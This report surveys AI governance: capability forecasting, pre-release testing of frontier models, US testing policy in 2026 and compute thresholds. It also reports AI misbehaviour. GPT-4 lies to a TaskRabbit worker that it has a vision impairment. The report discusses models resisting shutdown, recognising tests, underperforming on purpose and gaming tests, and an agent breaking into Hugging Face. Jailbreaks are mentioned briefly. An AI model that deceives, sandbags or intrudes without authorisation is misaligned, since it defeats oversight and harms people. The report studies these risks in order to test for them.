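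Schaeffer later supplied some of the best evidence for this reply. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how closely a model's result on each question correlated with its training compute. On a benchmark of science questions, the probability a model assigned to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written, was strongly correlated with compute for about 90% of the questions. When they compared the correct answer only with the other listed options, that figure fell to about 40%. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

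Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. A small model might give the right answer a probability of 20% and the most likely wrong answer 10%, and so choose correctly. A larger model might give them 30% and 40%, and so choose wrongly, even though it rates the right answer as more likely than the small model did. In the 2023 paper, switching to the Brier score, which gives partial credit, had made LaMDA's jumps disappear. It did not solve this problem, because a curve that looks smooth after the fact can still have been hard to predict.

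### What the objection means for a regulator

If Schaeffer and colleagues are right about most of the jumps, dangerous abilities will usually develop gradually. That helps a regulator only if someone has been measuring the improvement and knows at what point an ability becomes dangerous.

If a cyberattack takes ten steps, with the same probabilities as in the table above, a tester who records only whether the whole attack works will see success rise from 11% to 90% over perhaps two or three models. Scoring each step would show a gradual rise from 80% to 99% and give some warning, but somebody has to break the attack into steps, build a test for each one, and run the tests on every new model. This is feasible for many cyberattacks but harder for something like planning a biological attack, where CSET doubts that a suitable gradual measure would be easy to develop. CSET also notes that researchers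 took almost a year after GPT-4's release to plan and carry out a trial of whether such models help people devise biological weapons plans.

The success rate at which a model becomes dangerous depends partly on the attackers and the defences, so a regulator would need to know something about both, as well as the model's score. A model that succeeds 11% of the time is a limited threat if the victim notices the first failed attempt and shuts the attacker out. But an attacker who can make ten independent attempts with the same model has about a two in three chance of succeeding at least once.

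*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a way to run fewer trials with people. Researchers would first use trials to measure the uplift from existing models. They would then model the statistical relationship between uplift and scores on public benchmarks, and use it to estimate the uplift from new models. They would run further trials only for spot checks and for models whose estimated uplift passed a set limit. A regulator could do much of this without a company's cooperation. However, the estimates depend on older models, and a new model may be dangerous in a way that the old benchmarks do not capture. The scores that predict biological risk may also differ from those that predict cyber risk.

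The objection therefore favors more frequent testing over less testing. Anderljung and colleagues had already suggested that developers experiment on small versions of a planned model to predict its abilities, and take precautions before training the full version. Such experiments are more useful if abilities grow gradually and the right measurements can detect them, but would be pointless if abilities appeared without any earlier signs.

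### Gains after release

A model's abilities can also improve after its developer finishes training it. The metric debate does not apply to these gains, because they do not involve a larger model. Anderljung and colleagues call them "post-deployment enhancements" and describe several kinds.

The simplest method is better prompting. Users discovered that models solve many problems better when told to think step by step, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. It costs nothing and requires no access to the model's weights. People can also have a language model write and compare many prompts, then keep the ones that work best.

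Tools such as calculators and search engines also help, without any change to the model. Developers can also build a model into a larger program that calls it repeatedly.

Fine-tuning changes a model by training it further on a smaller set of data about a particular task, so tests of the original model may not apply to the fine-tuned version. Companies often let customers fine-tune models through a paid service, and anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune a model whose weights are public.

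These gains can depend on a model's size. Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more, and that it could make smaller models' answers worse. A developer who tried the technique on a small model and saw no benefit could reasonably have dropped it, and would then have underestimated what the large model could do.

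Because of such gains, a single test before release is not enough. Anderljung and colleagues suggested repeating a lighter version of the risk assessment, perhaps every three months, and before any large update. If a model turned out to be riskier than expected, the developer would restrict it further or withdraw it. The developer cannot do either once the weights are public, so the test before such a release has to allow for improvements that nobody has invented yet.

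### Forecasting in 2025 and 2026

The claim that nobody can foresee a model's abilities was likely to weaken as forecasting improved. One way to forecast these abilities is to ask people for predictions. According to CSET, researchers who entered a forecasting competition in 2021 greatly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tests a year later, but their forecasts the following year were much more accurate.

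Another approach is to extrapolate from small models, with disappointing results so far. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores jumped, fell, went up and down, or showed no clear trend. Small changes in the experiment could also change the trend. On one common-sense test, scores followed a clean trend in one study but rose and fell in another, partly because the studies offered different numbers of answer choices. Many of these models were tiny by current standards, so the 39% is not an estimate for frontier models, but it is a reason to check a trend before relying on it.

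Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a cause of jumps that gradual scoring does not remove. They trained models of the same size several times, changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices in training. On some tasks the models split into two groups, one that had learned the skill and one that hadn't, with few in between. The chance of learning the skill rose steadily with model size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size would see a sudden breakthrough, at a size that depended partly on the seed. A company is unlikely to train its largest model several times, so testers need to examine the actual model it plans to release.

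Researchers have made more progress on predicting loss. Lourie and colleagues showed in *Small-Scale Experiments* that scaling laws hold even for models with as few as 4 million parameters, if researchers tune the training settings very carefully. They had to try 256 combinations of settings at each size to get an accurate law. They also rely on an earlier finding that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they learned from the same data. This is useful for comparing two designs, but a new frontier model will often have a lower loss than any earlier model, so the developer has no model with the same loss to compare it to.

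Some researchers look for warning signs during training instead. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports on 466 training runs with small models that learn a skill abruptly. Forecasts of when the skill would appear could work well under familiar conditions, but their uncertainty estimates did not carry over to new conditions. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes a method for predicting from training measurements whether a model will later learn to game its tests. Given one model that will and one that will not, the method ranks them correctly about 82% of the time. The method would help a developer decide which training runs to watch, but it is too unreliable to replace a test of the finished model.

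Forecasting the effects of fine-tuning is difficult too. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tested whether leading language models could predict whether a set of training data would make another model behave badly. The models were not naturally good at it. Better forecasts would be especially useful for models that customers can fine-tune.

Researchers writing in 2026 still consider the problem unsolved. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) says that performance on particular tasks is still hard to predict reliably, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the sudden appearance of emergent abilities as disputed.

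### The strongest and weakest premises now

The premise that some new abilities could be dangerous has gained the most support since 2023 and is now the strongest of the four. In 2023 the evidence was mostly predicted toxic molecules and written plans. Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, has tested AI models' cyber abilities since that year. In 2024 the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. When the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks in a controlled setting. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for security work. The model's skills came from training in coding, reasoning and acting independently, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

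The same case counts against the premise that abilities appear suddenly, which is now the argument's weakest premise. The institute called Mythos Preview a step up from earlier models, but it had watched cyber abilities improve rapidly for years and had made its tests harder to keep up. Nobody following those results should have been surprised that a more capable model was better at hacking. Some sudden jumps are probably real, as the work on random seeds suggests, but many of the original examples depended on all-or-nothing scoring.

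The argument for testing does not depend on sudden jumps in capability. It needs only the premise that capabilities are hard to foresee, which holds in a weaker form than in 2023. Experts can often predict which abilities will improve, but not how good a particular model will be at a particular dangerous task. The premise that overall performance improves smoothly is well supported for loss, but it explains less of models' progress than it did. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how developers now improve models through further training on multi-step problems and by letting them search longer for an answer. A scaling law for next-token prediction does not cover these gains.

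Unpredictability also makes testing harder. If nobody can foresee which abilities a model will have, testers cannot be sure what to test for. They can check for dangers they already fear, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, but a foundation model has too many possible uses to check them all. Even a thorough search cannot prove that a model lacks an ability, since a cleverer prompt might reveal it. The argument for testing is therefore strong for known dangers that could appear at an unknown time, but much weaker for dangers nobody has imagined.

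Anderljung and colleagues partly recognised this. They noted that developers had learned a great deal about their models' limits by releasing them to some users first, and they quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said that a company has to deploy a model "to a million people" before it discovers some of what the model can do. A gradual release lets a developer learn from users while it can still withdraw the model, but it also makes the first users part of the test.

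## Testing models before release

Pre-deployment testing means evaluating a finished or nearly finished model before its developer releases it. This is necessary if nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. Lawyers had proposed official checks on AI products years before 2023. The newer idea was to test whether a model built for no particular purpose could contribute to a disaster.

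### From threat to decision

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) gave an early and detailed account of pre-release testing. Its 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and non-profits. Three of them (Lewis Ho, Yoshua Bengio and Allan Dafoe) also co-wrote the July paper on international institutions. The May paper describes a procedure with roughly five steps.

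Testers first choose which threat to test for. Shevlane and colleagues consider only extreme harm, for example tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and list nine abilities that could contribute to it. Most of these, such as hacking, manipulation and acquiring weapons, are useful for attacking people or systems. Others would help a model evade human control, such as the ability to tell a test from real use.

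Next, the testers build a dangerous-capability evaluation, which checks whether the model can do something harmful, whether or not it tends to. Google DeepMind was working on a game called "Make-me-say", in which a model has to steer an unsuspecting person into saying a particular word. Ideally the tasks range from easy to very hard, so that testers can see successive models approach a dangerous level. Testers also have to draw out abilities a model doesn't show at first, by rewording prompts, fine-tuning the model or giving it tools. They should also test versions from before the developer's safety training, because a finished model may refuse a task it can do.

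The third step is to test what the model is inclined to do, which is called an alignment evaluation. Testers look for a model that pursues goals nobody gave it, resists being shut down, or works with other AI systems against people's interests. When asked, a model may answer that it has no objection to being switched off, yet still try to prevent it when it has a real chance. Testers can instead set up "honeypots", staged situations in which the model seems to have an opportunity to misbehave. Shevlane and colleagues expected these evaluations to be the hardest to build, because a model has to behave well in every setting and testers can try only some of them.

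The results then go into a risk assessment. Under the paper's rule of thumb, a model counts as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. A well-behaved model with dangerous abilities therefore still counts as dangerous. Its developer could release it only with very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that it behaves as intended.

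The last step is deciding whether and how to release the model. A developer can add safeguards, offer the model to a few customers first, and widen access as evidence accumulates, and testing continues after release.

| Step | Who does it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a threat | The developer, with specialists in fields such as weapons and hacking | Knowledge of how an attack would work |
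| Test ability | The developer's staff, outside researchers, independent auditors | At least the ability to send the model inputs; preferably fine-tuning and a version without safeguards |
| Test inclination | The same people | The same access, and ideally the model's weights and internal activity |
| Assess the risk | The developer, with auditors or regulators reviewing its reasoning | Test results and the plan for release |
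| Decide on release | The developer, within any limits the law sets | The risk assessment |

The developer's own staff know the model best and have the fullest access to it, so Shevlane and colleagues see no substitute for internal testing. Because the developer also wants to sell the model, they suggest an internal safety team that reports to the company's leaders rather than to the people building the model, along with outside auditors, of whom there were very few in 2023.

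### The outside tests of GPT-4

OpenAI had already tried much of this. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, began recruiting outside experts the same month, and released the model on 14 March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, more than 50 experts took part, from fields including chemistry, nuclear risks, cybersecurity, law and education. Most did "red teaming", which means searching for flaws as an attacker would. They found that an early version, with few safeguards, could help people plan attacks and find websites selling illegal goods. OpenAI used their findings to train the model to refuse more such requests.

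The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an American non-profit, ran the test closest to the five steps. It examined the threat of "autonomous replication", in which a model copies itself to other computers and gathers money and other resources without human help. ARC connected GPT-4 to a program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. The researchers then checked whether it could do what it would need to keep running on a rented server, such as setting up another language model, hiding its traces and hiring people online.

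In one trial, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to get help with a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. The episode became a famous example of AI deception. It also illustrates a hazard of testing, because the model was interacting with a real person.

ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of doing so. But ARC could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI released GPT-4 even though, by its own account, a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning.

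ARC's testing team, which later became the independent organisation METR, did test the released model. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) tested programs built on GPT-4 and Claude on 12 tasks, and the programs completed only the easiest. The released version of GPT-4 completed three more tasks than an early version. ARC's conclusion was still right, but the difference between versions could have mattered with a more capable model.

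ARC also had no say in the release. OpenAI chose the testers, decided what access they got and set the release date. No law required OpenAI to have the model tested.

### Earlier plans for approval before sale

Regulators have controlled the sale of other products in this way for generations. In 1937 a liquid medicine killed about a hundred Americans, and the next year Congress required drug companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it. In *An FDA for Algorithms*, which he circulated in 2016, the American lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that would keep certain algorithms off the market until trials had proved them safe and effective. He reasoned that programs that learn from data resemble complex drugs, since even experts may be unable to predict or explain their effects. Tutt's paper already contained much of the argument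 from unpredictability that appeared in the 2023 proposals for international bodies.

The lawyer Matthew Scherer suggested a gentler system in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* in 2016. Companies could apply to a new agency for certification by submitting results from tests that followed the agency's rules. They could sell AI without a certificate, but would then be strictly liable for harm, meaning victims would not have to prove carelessness. Makers of certified systems would face more limited liability. One advantage of this scheme was that the agency would not have to block any releases, though fear of lawsuits does little to restrain a company if the possible damage exceeds everything it owns.

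In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which would require providers of "high-risk" systems to show before sale that the systems met the law's requirements. They would do this through a conformity assessment, a procedure already used under EU rules for toys and machinery, and most providers could assess themselves. Systems were classed as high-risk based on their use, such as sorting job applications or judging whether someone should get a loan, and testers would measure them against standards suited to their "intended purpose".

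A foundation model has no single intended purpose to test it against. A tester can compare a recruitment program's choices with those of a fair recruiter, but no such standard exists for a model that people may use to write poems, debug software or look up toxins. Shevlane and colleagues argue, against the draft AI Act, that a model with dangerous enough abilities can cause harm even in a use that looks harmless. Their tests therefore start from possible disasters rather than the product's intended use, and the final AI Act takes both approaches.

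Assessing a product with many uses and testing it for misuse both have some precedents outside AI. A new chemical can have many uses, and regulators assess the substance itself. The FDA asks the makers of some drugs to study how likely people are to abuse them.

Testing a model's inclinations is one of the few parts of the 2023 proposals with a good claim to be new to the regulation of any technology. A drug works the same way whether or not it is in a trial. Volkswagen's diesel cars did behave differently when tested, but only because engineers had deliberately written software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution during them. A model might learn to behave well only when it is being tested without anyone having intended it, and older product rules have no obvious equivalent of a test for that.

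### Testing in the international designs

The international designs of 2023 adopted testing quickly but in little detail. Ho and colleagues mention risk assessments "before training or deployment" in a footnote, as one of several safety protocols that states might adopt. They list "audits / evaluations" among the functions of international bodies, under monitoring compliance, next to certificates and licences. They also want their proposed AI Safety Project to study how to evaluate models. They do not describe any specific test or say what result would count against a model.

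OpenAI's founders proposed an agency that could restrict deployment, which would have given testing more force. But the safety standards it was to enforce did not exist yet, so it would have had nothing to test against. Trager and colleagues would have left national regulators to license deployment.

Testing models in their home countries is the most practical arrangement because trade secrets don't have to leave the country, but it requires governments to trust each other's tests. Governments already do this in aviation. Under the 1944 treaty that founded the ICAO, states accept one another's certificates of airworthiness if the rules behind them meet the organisation's minimum standards. A similar treaty for AI would need an agreed minimum test, which none of the 2023 designs included.

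Testing models before release was new to proposals for international AI bodies, but Tutt and Scherer had already worked out versions of it in their writing on AI governance, though not for general-purpose models. ARC had also tested GPT-4 and a Claude model before Shevlane and colleagues published their procedure.

### Joint tests by Britain and the United States

Governments and companies backed state-led testing at Bletchley in November 2023, and Britain and the United States set up institutes that could do it. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier company. Many of the other leading developers have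 since offered their models for testing, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida.

The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024, and OpenAI's o1 before its release that December. They examined the models' abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development. On 40 public cybersecurity challenges, o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best of the earlier models. The American testers also tried publicly known "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) on Sonnet, and most of them worked.

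Two governments carried out these tests on named models without needing a treaty. But the institutes published their results only after the models were on sale, and called them preliminary because time and resources had been limited. Neither institute could have blocked a release. Sonnet was not withdrawn after the finding about jailbreaks. That may have been reasonable for a model of modest abilities, but no rule would have required the withdrawal of a more dangerous one.

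### The US order of June 2026

American testing became more formal in 2026, and arguably less voluntary. President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on 2 June, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which they can work with officials to choose. The public gets access after those partners.

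The scheme is narrower than what Shevlane and colleagues proposed. Its benchmark concerns cyberattacks, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but dangerous in biology could fall outside it. The order does not mention tests of what a model is inclined to do, and it states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or "preclearance" for new models. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* presents this as a rejection of an "FDA for AI", an idea that had circulated in Washington for weeks. It adds that a mandatory system would need exactly this kind of government benchmark for dangerous ability.

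Events soon cast doubt on whether testing was voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, which returned on 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". Officials cleared a wider launch on 8 July, and OpenAI went ahead the next day. Google also let the government see its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release that month, according to Forlini (2026) in *Fortune*.

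Critics from different camps concluded that the United States now had licensing in all but name. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had predicted this when Trump signed the order. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI agreed to the request, and outsiders can't know what would have happened if it had refused, but it had good reason to cooperate after watching a competitor lose its best products. An ordinary licensing system would at least include published criteria and a way to appeal.

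Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). In early August officials presented the final version to companies at a meeting where nobody could scan or photograph it. A month later, people in the industry still did not know how to submit a model, who would review it or exactly which models counted. One source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the definition amounted to the government saying "you know what I mean".

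*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the text on 1 September. The government agreed that month to look for a narrower set of documents, but on 30 October it refused to release any of them. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), by Bot Mutiny, describes the official list, which covers 60 pages. The framework takes up seven. Another 28 records are messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access to a covered model. The first dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were apparently approving customers before the rules for doing so were finished.

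The framework was still secret in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Hiding the test questions makes sense, but it doesn't justify hiding the rules on who submits a model and what happens next. The secrecy also matters outside the United States. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, lists as an open question whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, joint tests like those of 2024 would be much harder to repeat.

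### What tests can miss

A test can show that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. Suppose a model completes an attack once in every 1,000 attempts. Testers who try the attack 100 times have about a 90% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who tries 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

But testers can give themselves advantages that most attackers lack. If experts with a fine-tuned model, good tools and no safeguards still fall far short, an amateur with the public version will probably fail too. The access listed in the table above therefore affects how much a failed attempt shows. ARC's failure to make GPT-4 replicate itself would have been much stronger evidence that it couldn't if ARC had been able to fine-tune the model. Such results also become less reassuring as tools improve, so testers have to repeat the work.

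Models that recognise when they are being tested are a harder problem, and they have become more common since 2023. Keeping some tests private helps against models that have learned the answers, but not against a model that can tell from the situation that it is being tested. Shevlane and colleagues foresaw this problem and warned that testing could make it worse. If developers discard every model that fails and keep every model that passes, they may gradually select for training methods that produce models that only appear safe.

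The rule of thumb offers partial protection because evaluators assume the model is misaligned and consider only what it can do. A model could still hide an ability by doing badly on purpose. Fine-tuning it on the task makes this harder, and researchers can also study its internal activity for signs of deception. Both methods require access that companies seldom give outsiders.

Time is a simpler constraint. The White House considered a 90-day review before settling on a maximum of 30 days, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. Testers can run automated hacking challenges in that time, but not a trial of whether a model helps beginners in a laboratory. The Congressional Research Service lists too short a review and developers declining to take part among the possible gaps in the scheme. A law could set a minimum period instead,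 as Shevlane and colleagues suggested. Testers can also start on earlier versions during training, which leaves only the differences to check at the end. Testing only those earlier versions is risky, because the final model may differ. ARC never saw the final version of GPT-4 before its release, even though OpenAI had seven months.

Even with a perfect test, someone would have to decide what result should block a release. The FDA can weigh a drug's side effects against its benefit for a particular disease, but a general model's benefits and dangers are spread over thousands of uses. Shevlane and colleagues wanted regulation to make clear that models posing extreme risks should not be deployed, but they set no threshold. Companies have since set their own. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (August 2024) stated that the company could deploy only models whose risk, after safeguards, was "medium"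 or below, and could continue developing only those at "high" or below.

That rule was clear, and it showed that a company can set a definite limit. OpenAI replaced it the next year with one that depends more on whether safeguards are sufficient, and added that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection. In September 2026 Axios described OpenAI's newly released Astra as the first model to reach the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk. The old and new scales are not directly comparable, and strong safeguards may justify the release. But a limit does little to constrain a company that can rewrite it under competitive pressure. The NSA's threshold does not prohibit any release, because the order uses it only to decide which models the government may examine.

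Finally, a check at release misses models that a company uses only internally. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues gave the example of a coding assistant for AI researchers, which could insert subtle flaws into the software its developer relies on. They proposed testing such models before staff use them, and pausing training if early results were alarming. The danger had become real by 2026, after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Axios reported that the White House framework had no process for telling the public about incidents that models cause before release. The EU's AI Act does require providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

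Outsiders now check some of what happens inside AI companies. METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work, and a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic allowed this voluntarily, and another developer could refuse. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, has called voluntary reports insufficient and wants mandatory incident reporting and more visibility into internal use. Regulators who want to examine a model before anyone uses it, even internally, would need to know about it while it is still in training.

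## Compute thresholds tied to training runs

A regulator can examine a model during training only if someone reports the training. A compute threshold is a simple rule for when to report. Any developer whose training run will use more than a set amount of compute must tell the authorities. Developers plan the size of a run in advance, so they know before they start whether the rule applies. Choosing the threshold is harder. Since 2023, proposals have put it anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ FLOP, a 100,000-fold range.

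### Estimating the compute in a training run

A rule of thumb gives a language model's training compute from two numbers that its developer knows:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations each parameter requires for each token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies the parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameter then takes about four more.

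GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives its training compute as 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A model with a trillion parameters needs 6 × 10¹² operations per token, so it reaches 10²⁶ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, more than 50 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward training compute. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all its parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold.

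Officials also have to decide which computation to count toward a threshold. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, notes that no standard has been agreed. Most estimates cover only the final run that produces the base model and leave out test runs and later fine-tuning. The EU counts all computation meant to improve a model before its release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data.

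### Hardware as a point of control

The idea of governing AI through its hardware predates ChatGPT. Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that anyone can copy software and data, while chips come from a few companies whose products governments can monitor. Hwang called hardware "one tangible point of control" and suggested using export controls, industrial policy and technical standards, but did not propose a limit on training runs. Hwang also warned that the opportunity might not last, because researchers were looking for ways to train models on fewer examples, which could reduce the need for computing power.

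In the same year OpenAI published "AI and Compute", a short analysis that estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, an increase of more than 300,000-fold. The analysis placed well-known systems on a single scale, which made it natural to compare models by the number of operations used to train them. The scaling laws that researchers published from 2020 gave a reason to care about that number, because they related it to a language model's performance.

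Governments had used measured quantities as legal triggers long before the 2023 proposals. Nuclear inspectors count kilograms of plutonium, and in the 1990s the United States restricted exports of computers that could perform more than a certain number of operations per second. In October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. These rules apply to materials and machines, while a rule on training runs applies to how someone uses the machines, which is much harder to see from outside.

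Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out in March of that year how an inspector might check such a rule. (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind.) The scheme has three parts:

1. Each specialised chip occasionally saves a copy of the model weights in its memory, using built-in software that the owner cannot secretly change.
2. The owner keeps a record of every training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and check that the recorded training would have produced the saved weights.
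3. Countries that make chips keep track of each one, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

Inspectors would only need to examine a random sample of chips. If an illegal run had used 1% of a company's chips, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The scheme would also keep the company's data and models confidential.

Shavit compared the problem to uranium enrichment, which the IAEA inspects even though the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or material for bombs. Nindler's 2019 design used the IAEA's language but had nothing for inspectors to count. Chips could fill that gap, though imperfectly. When Shavit was writing, companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments might not be able to find them. The scheme also does nothing about small training runs or weights copied after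 an illegal run.

That same month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter that called on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The letter made large training runs a matter of public debate, but its threshold was impossible to check. OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4 (outside estimates later put it at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP), and a laboratory could not be sure how powerful a model would be before training it.

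### Where 10²⁶ came from

Anderljung's paper on frontier AI regulation added a specific number to the idea. An appendix suggests that regulators could assume that any foundation model trained with more than some amount of compute, "for example, 10²⁶ FLOP", might have dangerous capabilities. A footnote estimates that the computing alone for such a run would cost nearly $100 million or more. Anderljung and colleagues liked the simplicity of this approach, but did not firmly recommend it or any other. They used the same figure for a possible exemption, so that small companies and academics would know the rules did not apply to them. Shavit co-wrote the paper, and its acknowledgements thank Hwang.

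On 30 October 2023, President Biden's executive order required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes this threshold as a placeholder until the Department of Commerce wrote a more detailed definition. The passage above does not show that the White House took the number from Anderljung's paper. The paper first appeared in July, but the passage comes from the revised edition dated 7 November, eight days after the order.

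The order set a much lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, so it covered some specialised tools that Anderljung's definition of frontier AI left out. The order also had a rule for computing clusters with a capacity of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under 12 days.

The order's main threshold was higher than the training compute of any existing model. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) lists Google's Gemini Ultra as the largest model of 2023, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The order's reporting requirement therefore covered the next generation of models but not the current one, much as OpenAI had suggested in May.

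### Numbers in the international designs

The best-known international designs of 2023 gave few figures for compute thresholds. OpenAI's post gave none, and Ho and colleagues raised the reporting of training runs without specifying a minimum size. Trager and colleagues gave 10²⁴ as an example. The exact figures came mostly from people who wanted to stop the development of the most powerful systems.

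*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a complete draft treaty with two thresholds. States would regulate any system trained with more than 10²¹ FLOP and ban any system trained with more than 10²⁴. The lower threshold is about 1/300 of the compute used to train GPT-3, so the rules would have applied to many academic projects. The ban covers possession and use as well as development, so GPT-4 would have become illegal if outside estimates of its training compute are correct.

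Two related papers from the autumn of 2023 explain what would replace private development. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, proposed a single international facility and a worldwide ban on everyone else's training runs above "a set amount of computing power". *Taking control*, by Miotti and Akash Wasil, proposed that individual countries adopt a cap first, starting with the United States and Britain. *International Agreements on AI Safety* gives the threshold in *Taking control* as 10²⁴ and describes a similar treaty by Tolga Bilge with two thresholds.

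| Design from 2023 | Threshold | What would happen above it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No figure | Inspections, audits, limits on deployment |
| Ho and colleagues | No figure | Developers might report or register the run |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP, as an example | National licences for development and deployment |
| Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis | "A set amount" | Only one international facility could train such models |
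| Miotti | 10²¹ FLOP | Regulation |
| | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Bilge | 10²³ FLOP | Only a joint international laboratory could train such models |
| | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban |

The treaty drafts have lower thresholds than the US order because they have a different purpose. The order is meant to get reports on the newest models, so its threshold can be high enough to spare most companies the paperwork. The drafts are meant to address the concern that a single training run could end in human extinction. Nobody knows how much compute such a run would take, so their thresholds have to leave a large safety margin.

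None of the seven earlier designs compared above had a compute threshold tied to training runs, so this was an addition to proposals for international institutions. The idea combined Hwang's argument about hardware with new evidence about how language models improve with scale.

### The case for using compute

Compute has practical advantages as a legal trigger. It is a number, so a developer and a regulator who agree on how to count it should get the same answer. Developers can also calculate it before training, whereas a rule based on capability can't be applied until the model is finished.

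A large enough amount of compute is also hard to hide. At the chip speed used earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy 100,000 advanced chips for about a month. That many chips fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity. Governments can also deny people access to chips.

Only a few companies can afford training runs of this size, so a compute threshold burdens only firms that can also pay for lawyers and safety tests. Anderljung and colleagues list this as one of its advantages. A university laboratory with an annual budget of a few million dollars can ignore a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

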